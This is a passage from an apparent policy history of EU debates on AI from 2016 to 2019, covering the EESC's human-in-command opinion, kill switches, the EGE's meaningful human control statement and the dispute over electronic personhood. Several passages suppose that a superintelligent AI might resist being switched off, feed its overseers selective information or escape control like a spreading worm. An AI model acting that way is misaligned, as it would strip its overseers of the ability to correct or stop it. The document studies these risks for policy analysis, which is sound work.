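The list of 39 texts came from the foresight study that the Parliament's science and technology panel did for Delvaux's working group. The opinion covers superintelligence last, in two numbered paragraphs, compared with eight on work.

### Two paragraphs on superintelligence

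Near the start of the opinion, the EESC distinguishes narrow from general AI and credits recent progress in narrow AI to faster computers, large data sets and machine learning. It does not define superintelligence.

The opinion cites only one authority on the danger, Stephen Hawking. According to the EESC, he believed that the development of general AI will mean the end of humanity, and that AI will from then on develop at a pace people cannot match. But in the BBC interview quoted in Dataconomy's *Eminent Scientist Stephen Hawking Worried About the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The EESC changed "could" to "will". The Legal Affairs Committee had already cut a heavily hedged warning when the EESC adopted this unhedged one, though the EESC presented it as Hawking's opinion.

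Like recital I, the argument lacks an explanation of why an AI that develops faster than people can follow would harm them.

The EESC reports that some experts therefore favour a kill switch or reset button to shut down or restart an AI that is out of control or superintelligent. It does not name these experts or endorse the idea. The idea had been in the news for a year, since Myers (2016), in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, described work on a "red button" by Oxford University and Google's AI division, DeepMind. Orseau and Armstrong presented this research in *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

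An off switch is much more useful against an out-of-control AI that isn't superintelligent. If a faulty trading program is losing a bank millions, someone can cut its connection to the market. The program won't try to stop them, but a superintelligent system might. Newsweek quoted a talk in which Nick Bostrom asked why the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch" on humans. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The "big red button" is too late*, objected that an emergency button focuses on the point when a system has already "gone rogue".

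In the second paragraph of its opinion, the EESC recommends a human-in-command approach and adds that the discussion of superintelligence is important but overshadows the debate on AI's present effects. This complaint does not fit the Parliament well, since far more speakers in the February debate objected to electronic persons than raised superhuman AI. It better describes press stories about kill switches and robot revolts.

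The EESC still wanted people to consider the long term, and it asked for a balanced debate that avoids both doom-mongering and playing the risks down too far. It wanted policymakers, companies, unions, consumers and academics to watch together for "game-changers", including striking leaps in AI's abilities that might mean general AI was close. They would keep a list of these developments up to date so that governments could respond in time with policies or laws.

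This is the opinion's most practical idea about superhuman AI. It resembles the update clause that the Parliament had dropped from Delvaux's draft, but it would start earlier, at the first signs that general AI was coming. If Hawking was right about the pace of change afterwards, that is the only useful time to look. But the EESC did not define a leap, make any single body responsible for announcing one, or suggest what governments should do next. A group that includes AI companies and trade unions could easily argue about whether a leap had happened until it was too late to respond.

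The EESC also wanted policymakers to take targeted measures on AI safety and support work on safe and robust systems, rather than leave safety to industry. It mentioned that large companies had started initiatives for safe and responsible AI, citing OpenAI as an example. It noted that the part of the EU's research programme devoted to societal problems received less funding than the parts for basic science and industry, and that its share was shrinking.

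### From controlling a machine to choosing whether to use it

The first element of human-in-command is control of the machine itself. An EESC position paper (2019) states the principle in English as "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". By itself, this adds little to paragraph 3 of the Parliament's resolution, which calls for the same control in similar words.

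In the EESC's press release on the opinion, Muller added that people should decide "if, when and how" they use AI in everyday life. Before using AI for a kind of work, people would decide whether they want it to do that work at all. Her examples included care and medical decisions. If they do, they would choose which tasks to hand over, then set conditions, such as how transparent the system must be, and decide whether to accept any risk to their safety, privacy or autonomy.

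The opinion covers most of what the phrase "if, when and how" describes, though it doesn't use those words. The EESC asks for a decision on which choices people may leave to AI and when a human should intervene. It wants systems to meet safety requirements before anyone uses them. It also wants employees to help design the AI they will use at work, so that they keep enough autonomy and control and still enjoy their jobs.

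This reflects a belief that technology is a matter of choice. In the Dutch version, the EESC writes that technology does not just "happen" to people, because governments, employers and unions can decide how to develop and use it. The Polish translation says instead that technology is not taking control over us. A Polish reader could take this as reassurance about the danger Hawking described, although the sentence comes from the passage on jobs.

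Human-in-the-loop is a narrower idea, in which a person approves each decision before it takes effect. A bank clerk who must confirm each of a program's loan refusals is in the loop. But if the clerk's managers bought the program without asking staff or customers, and nobody can explain its refusals, the bank falls well short of what Muller wanted. A town council that debates automatic traffic lights, tests them, installs them and keeps the right to remove them is in command, even though no human approves each change from red to green.

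Both kinds of control are useful, and each can fail without the other. A clerk who has to confirm hundreds of refusals a day will soon stop reading them. A council that reviews its traffic lights every five years may miss a fault that an attentive operator would notice in an afternoon.

Muller did not always use the term in the broad sense. According to *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018), she wanted the degree of risk to determine who decides. Humans should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions if a human could explain the reasons for them. In this case she used "in command" to describe a human who could explain a machine's decision, which is a much smaller power than choosing whether the machine should make it.

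### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital is considering a system that looks for lung cancer in scans. Under human-in-command, the managers would ask whether the hospital wants AI in diagnosis, and for which part of the work, before comparing suppliers. They might let the system mark suspicious scans but leave the diagnosis, and the conversation with the patient, to a doctor.

The opinion also suggests good questions to ask before buying, which a hospital might never ask if it only required a doctor to sign each result. The hospital should find out whether the training data included patients like its own, and how the system handles scans unlike those it was trained on. It should ask whether the software will keep learning after installation, because test results from January may no longer hold in December. It also needs to know where patients' data go and whether a doctor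 can explain a result afterwards. Radiologists should be involved from the start.

The principle is less helpful when people disagree. Muller said that "we" decide, but a hospital's patients, doctors, managers and insurers may want different things. The principle also does not settle which decision is best. In an experiment that Commissioner Moedas had described to the Parliament, machines missed no cancers and medical experts missed 7 per cent. If that held in ordinary practice, managers who kept the machine out of their hospital would be fully in command, but the hospital would miss 70 of every 1,000 cancers that the machine would have found, and some patients would die as a result.

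Human control can also weaken without anyone choosing to give it up. The EESC warned that workers who use AI may lose important skills. If young radiologists rely on an AI system for ten years, their hospital will still have the right to switch it off, but may have nobody who can do the work without the system.

### An AI more capable than its overseers

Suppose a company is developing an AI that plans, persuades and writes software better than anyone who supervises it. Before the system goes into use, human-in-command is quite a demanding principle, and stricter than Delvaux's voluntary Charter. The government could refuse to allow the system, or allow it only for certain tasks. Under the EESC's safety rule, the company would have to prove that the system behaves safely even in unforeseen situations before releasing it.

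A single government's refusal would achieve little if a company elsewhere went ahead. The EESC partly anticipated this problem. It thought regional rules would not be enough and wanted the EU to lead the way to a global policy framework, though it did not explain why other powers would follow.

Once the system is running, the principle that "people retain control at all times" assumes that people can control an AI that surpasses them, which Delvaux had questioned. "Machines remain machines" doesn't settle this either, because a machine could resist being switched off without becoming a person. The overseers would have to judge the AI's work partly from information it gave them. They might also depend on it too much to stop it, like the hospital with no trained radiologists.

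A more generous reading of the EESC's opinion is that people should not build or use a system if they cannot keep control of it. The opinion supports this reading, since it makes responsible and safe development part of the approach. But then somebody has to find out beforehand whether control will last, and the EESC suggests no test for this beyond its general safety requirements.

### The case against legal personality for robots

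The EESC accurately described the Parliament's request as a proposal to investigate an "e-personality" under which robots could be liable for damage they cause. It opposed any form of e-personality for robots or AI systems, so its objection also covers software without a body.

The EESC's main argument is that liability law deters manufacturers from carelessness by making them pay for the harm their products cause. It feared that this effect would disappear if the robot bore the liability instead. Suppose, for example, that one in 1,000 of the invented care robots starts a fire like the one that cost a neighbour 190,000 euros. Under strict liability, the manufacturer can expect to pay 190 euros for each robot it sells, so a 100-euro heat sensor that prevents the fires is worth fitting. If the robot is the only defendant and the manufacturer risks only the 25,000 euros it has put into the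 robot's fund, the expected cost falls to 25 euros per robot. The sensor would then cost the manufacturer more than it saves, even though it would still prevent an expected 190 euros of damage to neighbours per robot.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive, because insurers might charge less for robots with the sensor. The EESC did not consider this. Its argument is also weaker if a robot's liability is added to the manufacturer's rather than replacing it. The Parliament had left open which of the two would apply.

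The EESC also objected to moral hazard in both the development and the use of AI. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. An owner might let a robot work near children, for example, knowing that the robot's fund would pay for any injury. Elsewhere, the EESC warned against shifting responsibility to an entity that nobody could effectively hold to account. The British newspaper City A.M. seems to have misunderstood "moral hazard", reporting in *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society* that the EESC feared the effect of legal status "on morality".

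The EESC gave no example of the abuse it feared, but a firm could give its riskiest work to a robot with almost no money in its fund, much as some businesses use shell companies to avoid liability.

The EESC's last argument was that the comparison between robots and companies fails because a natural person is always ultimately liable for a company. For financial liability, this is wrong in most cases. Shareholders in a limited company normally lose only what they invested, and if the company cannot pay, the people it harmed may get nothing. The argument is stronger if the EESC meant that the people who run companies can lose their jobs or go to prison for what they do. A fine changes a company's behaviour because its managers care about the result, but taking money from a robot's fund would not make the robot more careful unless somebody had designed it to respond that way.

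The EESC wanted an examination of whether national and EU rules on product liability, strict liability and the injured person's own fault were good enough, and new legal solutions if they were not. Most of these arguments came up again in the wider dispute over electronic persons, which lasted until 2019.

### Disagreement at the plenary

In *Livestream*, a Robohub notice from the day of the debate, Perlongo (2017) told readers to expect conflicting views, especially on legal personality for robots, but only 17 of the 176 members who voted opposed the text or abstained. The opinion does not record their reasons. Some may have disliked what Muller wrote about jobs or the large technology companies, so not all 17 necessarily favoured legal personality for robots.

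The list of eleven areas, like the rest of the opinion, was the position of the whole EESC, although City A.M. credited it to the Workers' Group. Only three members voted against the opinion, so the employers cannot have opposed it as a group, but only about half of the 350 members took part in the vote.

### The phrase after 2017

On 9 March 2018 the Commission announced it would set up an expert group on AI. Muller welcomed this at an EESC plenary later that month and said the Commission had fully taken up the EESC's requests. EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy* lists four of them: a code of ethics, a European infrastructure for AI, a check on existing laws, and more innovation. Monitoring for signs of general AI is not among the four. Hawking had just died, and Muller quoted him again, this time his remark that AI could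 be the best or the worst thing humanity had ever invented.

In June 2018 she said that the Commission's new AI strategy had followed her suggestions "almost 100%", according to Solal. She also called criminal liability for machines absurd, because there would always be a natural person to pursue. She had an interest in claiming success, and the EESC was less satisfied in *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019). It was pleased that the Commission had adopted "some of the principles" it had raised, but regretted the lack of specific measures on consumer rights, security and liability.

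The Commission appointed the expert group in June 2018, with Muller as a member. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 include human-in-command as one form of human oversight, alongside human-in-the-loop. The phrase likely came from the EESC through her, though she was one of about fifty experts.

The EESC's later texts kept the phrase "human-in-command" but dropped the discussion of superintelligence. The January 2019 position paper repeats the demand for control at all times and the objection to legal personality, but does not mention superintelligence. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI* (2018) reported a related worry that people might become subordinate to machines, but the EESC was concerned with working life.

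By May 2019 the EESC was treating fear of losing control partly as a problem of public understanding. In its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which members adopted by 210 votes to 2 with one abstention, it noted that people were clearly worried about control over machines, but that concerns about AI would presumably lessen as people learned what AI was and how it made decisions. That may be true of someone who is afraid of a chatbot, but Hawking's and Bostrom's worries did not come from knowing too little about the subject.

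The October 2019 opinion, by a different rapporteur, Franca Salis-Madinier, was more specific about human control. It said that people should always be free to decide differently from an AI system, and that workers should learn how to stop machines in an emergency, which the EESC called the "emergency brake principle". A warehouse packer could use such a brake on a robot arm, and it would work for the same reason that a kill switch works on a trading program. The EESC also doubted that oversight was enough to establish who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and asked for rules that assign responsibility to natural persons or legal entities. This wording takes account of companies that pay damages themselves, which the 2017 argument had not done.

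Muller returned as rapporteur for the EESC's opinion on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. She wrote it with a study group of 12 members from all three EESC groups, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller presents EESC opinion on EU Whitepaper on AI*. In the opinion, which the French AI news site ActuIA covered, the EESC still opposed any legal personality for AI. After the Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the EESC defended human-in-command, arguing that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros". Its examples were the police, courts, housing and social services, where decisions have a moral side and serious consequences for the people affected.

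The phrase "human in command" came from a trade union representative's text, but it was broad enough for employers to use too. In a later dispute over AI at work, the Employers' Group put forward a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. According to BIA's *EESC EMPLOYERS' GROUP LODGES COUNTER-OPINION*, the employers argued that the EU already had a comprehensive legal framework and only needed to enforce it to ensure that the "human in command" principle was followed.

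## The European Group on Ethics' statement of March 2018

The European Group on Ethics (EGE), the Commission's own ethics panel, published a statement on AI nine months after the EESC's opinion. Unlike Delvaux, the Parliament and the EESC, the panel did not mention AI that surpasses people. It focused on responsibility, arguing that only human beings are autonomous in the moral sense, so responsibility for what a machine does can never pass to the machine. This is a serious argument about who should answer for AI, but it does not settle whether people could lose control of it, the question in Delvaux's draft.

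### Why the panel published when it did

In October 2017 the EU's national leaders asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI with high ethical standards, which the Commission planned to present in April 2018. The EGE's statement came out on 9 March, the same day the Commission invited applications for its expert group on AI. The group's tasks included drafting ethics guidelines that would build on the statement. Carlos Moedas, who had answered the Parliament a year earlier, said in the press release that the statement "lays the groundwork for our reply" to the question of what society people want to live in.

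The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies issued its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) because its 15 members were concerned about a patchwork of unconnected initiatives. Some countries had already passed laws on matters such as self-driving cars, while others had not started. The members feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move to regions with lower standards. They mentioned the Parliament's robotics work as a response to the same problem. Their footnote gives the file number, Delvaux's name and the title of the committee report, but no date. If they used that version, they saw the sentence on AI surpassing human intellect without the warning of danger that had followed it in an earlier version.

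The rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called the statement the "cornerstone" of the coming guidelines, which is a little stronger than the Commission's wording.

### Autonomy in quotation marks

In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity of persons to make laws for themselves and to choose their own goals. The EGE wrote that this typically involves self-awareness and living by one's own reasons and values. A robot vacuum cleaner can find its way round a flat without an operator, but it did not choose the goal of cleaning floors. The panel therefore considered "autonomous" a misnomer for machines and put the word in quotation marks, including in the statement's title.

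The EGE argued that because no artefact is autonomous in the moral sense, "however advanced and sophisticated" it is, none can have the moral standing of a person. People do have human dignity, so they must be able to intervene in matters that concern them, and nobody should manage them like objects or data. The EGE also held that moral responsibility cannot pass to technology in any sense of the term, including causing something, having to account for it, having to pay compensation, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a social role.

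The panel's claim is weakest where it covers machines "however advanced". The definition excludes machines that have no self-awareness or values of their own, but doesn't show that no machine could ever have them, and the panel gave no further argument. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same distinction between autonomous beings and automata, but leaves open whether software could one day be autonomous in the sense of being responsible.

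In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) started from a similar idea of autonomy but argued that a truly autonomous machine is necessarily ethical. If Hooker is right, autonomy may be what people should want in a superintelligent machine, and the machines to worry about are very capable ones without moral autonomy. On the EGE's view, every very capable machine would lack moral autonomy.

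### What follows for legal personality

The EGE did not mention legal personality or electronic persons, but its argument counts against them. It said that forms of responsibility including the duty to pay compensation could not pass to a machine, and paying compensation was the whole purpose of the electronic person.

Delvaux had started from almost the same premise. Recital R of her draft for the European Parliament described a robot's autonomy as "purely technological", and recital AA of the adopted resolution repeats the phrase. But she thought greater autonomy made the question of robots' legal status more urgent, while the EGE held that a machine's independence made no difference to who is responsible for it.

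The argument is more convincing about morals than about law, because a legislator could accept everything the EGE wrote about moral autonomy and still give robots a legal status for convenience, as the law already does with companies. Ruling that out requires a practical objection, such as the EESC's fear that manufacturers would become careless. The EGE also asked governments to clarify who must pay for damage and wanted effective systems for mitigating harm, which might include a compensation fund.

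The panel also asked whether people might become "moral 'crumple zones'", put into a system only to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Holding people responsible is fair only if they have some real control. A bank clerk who must confirm hundreds of loan refusals a day, for example, is formally responsible for mistakes that nobody could catch at that speed.

### Meaningful human control

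The EGE called that kind of control "meaningful human control", a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons that it credited to the British campaign group Article 36. At a UN meeting on weapons in April 2015, Article 36 (2015) had asked for an explicit requirement of meaningful human control "over every individual attack". The EGE's looser version requires only that people, rather than software, have the final say over what a system does, which makes them morally responsible for the result. The panel saw broad agreement on this for self-driving cars as well as weapons, but acknowledged that the meaning of the phrase still needed work.

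Van den Hoven had already done some of that work. Nine days before the statement, he and Santoni de Sio published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which proposed two conditions that a system must meet.

The first is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. The paper describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It classified its test pictures correctly but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

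The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the condition, although together they have the necessary knowledge and commitment.

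Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons, rather than on the causal link between controller and machine, as classic engineering theories do. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is therefore not in meaningful control, but a car could be under meaningful control with nobody touching the wheel. Such control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may be fully in control of it.

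The EGE included none of this detail, and it misstated how much support the principle had. It wrote that most states in the UN weapons talks had endorsed the sentence "Autonomous Weapons Systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited". As Stop Killer Robots' *UN rapporteurs call for ban* shows, the sentence comes from a report by two UN special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, on the policing of assemblies. Many states wanted to keep human control over weapons, but only nine had called for a ban by November 2015, according to figures that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote. Support has grown a great deal since. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that more than 120 countries favoured negotiating a treaty, and 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026.

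### The nine principles

The panel based its principles on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and offered them as a first step towards guidelines, global standards and legislation.

| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Limits on classifying people by algorithm; people should know when they are dealing with a machine |
| Autonomy | Human freedom to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions; transparent and predictable systems |
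| Responsibility | AI that serves the global good, as democratic processes define it; a precautionary approach |
| Justice, equity and solidarity | Equal access, a fair share of the benefits, and action against biased data |
| Democracy | Public debate on key decisions about AI; protection of political choice from manipulation |
| Rule of law and accountability | Access to justice and a clear allocation of responsibility |
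| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Strict tests before release, covering users' safety, reliability and resistance to hacking |
| Data protection and privacy | Informed consent; perhaps new rights to human contact and to freedom from profiling |
| Sustainability | Protection of the preconditions for life on Earth and of the environment for future generations |

The principles of autonomy, responsibility and safety matter most for control over advanced systems. The autonomy principle is close to the EESC's human-in-command approach. The EGE supported it with a good reason, which is that users who cannot understand or predict a system cannot step in or shut it down when they think this is morally necessary. But users also need time to act and a system that lets them. For example, a trader may understand what a faulty program is doing but still act minutes too late.

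The responsibility principle could support stronger measures. Under it, applications of AI should not pose "unacceptable risks of harm to human beings", and a regulator who believed Delvaux's warning could cite those words to keep a system off the market. Tests under the safety principle would provide results for that regulator to use. But the panel did not say what level of risk is unacceptable or who would decide.

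### Silence on general AI and superintelligence

The statement does not mention general AI, superintelligence or existential risk. It also does not use the term "value alignment", which means making an AI system pursue what people actually want, though the EGE came close to the idea when it asked for systems whose effects "align with a plurality of fundamental human values and rights".

The panel addressed the long term in its sustainability principle, where it mentioned the continued prosperity of humankind and strategies to stop future technologies from harming human life and nature. The policies it recommended for this purpose were environmental. Elsewhere the panel complained that current discussions lacked an overview of the systems likely to arrive "in the next decade", a shorter period than the 10 to 15 years in the Parliament's resolution.

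The EGE was much more forthright about unpredictability. It wrote that the actions of learning systems are often no longer intelligible or open to human scrutiny, and that many such systems operate in the world unsupervised and may do things their designers did not foresee. Its examples included AlphaZero, a program that went from complete ignorance of chess to world-champion level in four hours, and Google Brain's work on AI that "allegedly" built AI better and faster than people could. The panel used both to show how opaque the technology had become, though somebody worried about superhuman AI would have treated them as early signs of it.

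The EGE also knew of at least one document that deals with the larger danger, the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles. It called them one of the leading efforts towards responsible AI. Five of the 23 principles concern longer-term issues. One calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. The EGE reported the number of principles and what sort of people had signed them, but not their content. It treated other documents the same way, including a policy paper on ethical design by the engineers' association IEEE and the draft Montreal Declaration on responsible AI.

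This omission was common at the time. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reports that none of the guidelines it examined discussed malevolent general AI or existential threats. The Asilomar principles did address such risks, so this is not true of the whole field, but it is true of the EGE's statement. The panel did not explain why it left the subject out. Van den Hoven may have found it a distraction, since he and Santoni de Sio agreed with a call to move away from "myths and dreams about full autonomy" and look at real systems.

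### Moral status and loss of control

The EGE's central claim concerns the nature of machines, while recital I of the draft report concerned what they could do, so the panel could be right about moral autonomy and Delvaux also right about the danger. A computer worm has no values and never chose a purpose, yet its author may be unable to recall it once it has spread. An AI that planned better than its makers could escape their control in the same way, without being a person in any sense.

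The statement also has an internal difficulty. The EGE wrote that humans should remain in control "and thus" be morally responsible, which makes responsibility depend on control. If people lose control of a system, part of the basis for holding them responsible disappears. The machine cannot be responsible either, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. The panel's position depends on people staying in control, but the panel does not show that they can.

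Its rapporteur's paper contains a good reply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insisted that tracing does more than find someone to blame after an accident, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. A director who must answer for an AI system has a strong reason to ask, before its release, whether anyone understands it. If nobody does, the system fails the tracing condition and the company should not use it. A strictly applied rule that keeps humans responsible would therefore keep an uncontrollable AI out of use, whatever its moral status. The rule would not require the overseers to be cleverer than the machine, as long as the machine reliably responded to their reasons.

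The success of this reply depends on whether people can do what the rule demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeated a former war crimes prosecutor's list of six things a general must consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, from its range and accuracy to whether the enemy could take it over. They doubted that commanders would manage this just because the procedures required it. Tracking is also hard to verify. The wolf classifier looked reliable until somebody thought of huskies in the snow, and a system with far wider abilities would have to be tested in far more situations.

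Van den Hoven did not expect principles to be enough. In July 2018, he called for institutions to inspect, test and certify AI, like those for food, aviation and traffic, and said that none existed for AI (Roberts, 2018, *Digital age 'desperately' needs ethical and legal guidelines*).

More recent work has sought ways to control faster and more independent systems. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that putting a person in charge guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human ability. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains little from the secretary, but if she reviews only general patterns, she may discover a breach of confidence too late. They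 propose that she set in advance the secretary's rules and values and the conditions under which it must refer matters back to her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. She would have to answer for the secretary's actions even when she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

This is close to what the EGE wanted, since a human stays responsible and has specific tasks to carry out. It also relies on learning from mistakes. The head of the group can apologise for a tactless email and change the rule that allowed it, but in the case Delvaux described, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

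## The dispute over electronic personhood, 2016 to 2019

The first detailed case against electronic persons came from a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had itself requested from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. Nevejans later wrote an open letter against the idea, which more than 250 people had signed by June 2018. Several legal scholars defended a limited status for machines, although few wanted exactly what Delvaux had described. Both sides tended to mix three separate questions: whether a robot could deserve rights, who pays for the damage it causes, and who controls it. EU bodies rejected electronic persons from 2019 on.

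### The committee's own study

Nevejans completed *European civil law rules in robotics* in October 2016, while members were still proposing amendments to the draft report. She approved of much of the draft, including its plan to update the law once robots became more autonomous. Her main objection was to legal personality, which she called "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

Nevejans began with two reasons lawmakers might have for giving legal personality to something that isn't human. The first is that it resembles people. Campaigners want personality for animals, for example, because some animals are conscious and can suffer. This could not be Delvaux's reason, because she had not claimed that robots feel anything. The second reason is practical, as with companies, which have personality so that they can take part in legal life. A company does this only through the people who represent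 it, and Nevejans considered it "a mere empty shell" without them.

If a human acts on the robot's behalf, Delvaux's electronic person is a fiction that achieves nothing. Otherwise the robot itself has to act in law, and Nevejans could not see how something without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own could do that, especially within the 10 to 15 years the draft covered.

A legal fiction can be useful even when there is a human behind it, contrary to the claim that it would be pointless. If a woman runs a bakery alone through a company, the company keeps her house separate from the bakery's debts. Whether anyone should be able to keep a robot's debts separate in this way is a serious question, but the separation would certainly have an effect.

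Her point about compensation is much stronger. She thought insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would serve victims far better than a new kind of legal person. Delvaux's list had included insurance, a fund and the new legal status, so Nevejans was in effect asking the committee to keep options (a) to (e) and drop (f). An insurer would pay the neighbour whose flat burned in the earlier example, and it would make little difference whether the claim named the robot or its manufacturer.

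Nevejans also wanted to ban the phrase "robots' liability" from any future law and refer instead to vicarious liability for robots, under which a person would answer for a robot much as an employer answers for an employee. If a buyer had installed a new application on an open-source robot, the application's programmer would normally be liable for the harm it caused. If the fault lay in the robot's original algorithm, the designer or producer would be liable. She admitted that deciding who was ultimately responsible "would remain tricky", even under strict liability, so her proposals only narrowed the gap Delvaux had described.

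### Fear of robots and the tone of the draft

Nevejans thought the draft's vocabulary would alarm people. Europeans had grown up with the Golem and later stories like it, she wrote in *European civil law rules in robotics*, whereas the Japanese had Astro Boy, a friendly robot from a post-war comic. South Korea could put "intelligent robots" in the title of a law without frightening anyone. In Europe, she feared, a law on "smart robots" would either revive old fears or lead customers to expect a thinking machine and be disappointed. She preferred "autonomous robots". She also worried that the term "electronic person" could reignite fear of artificial beings.

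Nevejans wrote that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had revived the fear with their warnings in 2014 and 2015, and "not without justification". She then cited recital I, Delvaux's warning about AI that surpasses human intellect, and drew from it a point she considered "worth reiterating", that humanity must remain able to control its creations. Her reading went slightly further than the recital, in which Delvaux wrote that AI could challenge that ability without saying what people should do about it.

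Nevejans was more worried than Delvaux about self-aware robots. Recital L had mentioned the possibility in passing, and she complained about how calmly the draft treated it. She thought that conscious robots, if they were also faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, could cause the collapse of humanity in its current form. She wanted strict regulation of any research that might make a robot conscious. She also suggested that the proposed European agency could identify and regulate fields of research that might endanger humanity, such as self-replicating robots.

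This addressed recital I more directly than anything in the draft's own Charter did. Its weakness is the link to consciousness, since the danger in recital I did not depend on machines being conscious.

The committee did almost the opposite of what Nevejans had recommended. It weakened the clause on electronic persons but kept it. It also kept the term "smart robots" and Asimov's laws, which she considered a literary device that Asimov had left vague for the sake of his plots. It removed the warning she had wanted to repeat and the update clause she had praised. It is unclear how many members had read her study.

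Some roboticists were just as unconvinced by electronic personhood. In *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, supported most of the committee's work and regretted that the press had concentrated on personhood, which he called "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". He also pointed out that the idea was inconsistent with the draft report's code of conduct, which names humans, not robots, as the responsible agents.

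### The open letter of April 2018

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first communication on AI. Nevejans (2018) explained in *AI and Robotics*, an appeal for signatures, that she feared the communication might include legal personality for robots and had written the letter to prevent this.

The number of signatories grew over time. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 experts from 14 countries shortly before publication. *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* (Hansens) gave 162 a few days later. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a Utrecht University researcher who had signed, gave a total of 257 by 8 June. The signatories included computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists, health specialists and company directors.

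The signatories wanted European rules on robots that would protect users and third parties, but they objected to paragraph 59(f), the clause on electronic persons. Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that they called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

The robotics experts accused the Parliament of an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also thought that the Parliament understood only superficially how robots learn, and that films and sensational announcements had distorted its picture of them. They believed the clause rested on the false idea that nobody could prove liability for the damage advanced robots cause.

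There was good evidence for this at the time. The robots and programs of 2018 did well only at narrow tasks. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, told Delcker that politicians were getting the wrong idea from Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had received Saudi citizenship and appeared at the United Nations. RENFORCE Blog reported that two speakers at a seminar in Utrecht that May argued that people could still trace the human contribution to a robot's actions. Its author also doubted whether the Parliament's definition of autonomy could identify the right machines, since under a loose reading even the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, is "taking decisions".

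But the signatories overstated what the Parliament had claimed. The adopted resolution states that ordinary liability rules "will not suffice" for robots that take autonomous decisions, which is a weaker claim than that liability is impossible to prove. The clause on electronic personhood also concerned "the long run", so the limits of robots in 2018 were a reason to delay the idea, not to reject it permanently.

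Delvaux replied on 13 April that the Parliament had only asked for an analysis. According to Hansens, she also complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which she found all the more surprising because some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind it. Nevejans had indeed contributed. Delvaux added that she preferred the risk management approach to a legal status for robots. She told Delcker that she had wanted to start a public debate, and that electronic personality might turn out to be "not a good idea".

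Even a request for a study gives an idea a standing it doesn't have in a law journal, and Delvaux had earlier gone a little further than requesting a study. In her 2016 interview with Weng, she asked, "Should the owner still be liable for damage caused by his smart robot?" and offered electronic personality as one possible way forward. The reply also doesn't address the experts' objections to the idea itself. The Utrecht researcher knew that the Parliament had asked only for an analysis but signed anyway, believing the clause should have rested on more thorough research.

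### Would an electronic person have human rights?

The signatories rejected three existing models for a robot's legal status. The first was the natural person, meaning a human being. They argued, in the text printed in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, that a robot with this status would have rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. These would clash with the rights of humans and contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

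Nevejans had illustrated the problem in her study. She asked whether a robot could refuse to cross a dangerous area because it might be destroyed, whether a farm robot could demand leave, and whether a care robot could insist on a salary before looking after an elderly patient. If so, she wrote, nobody would have a reason to build or buy one.

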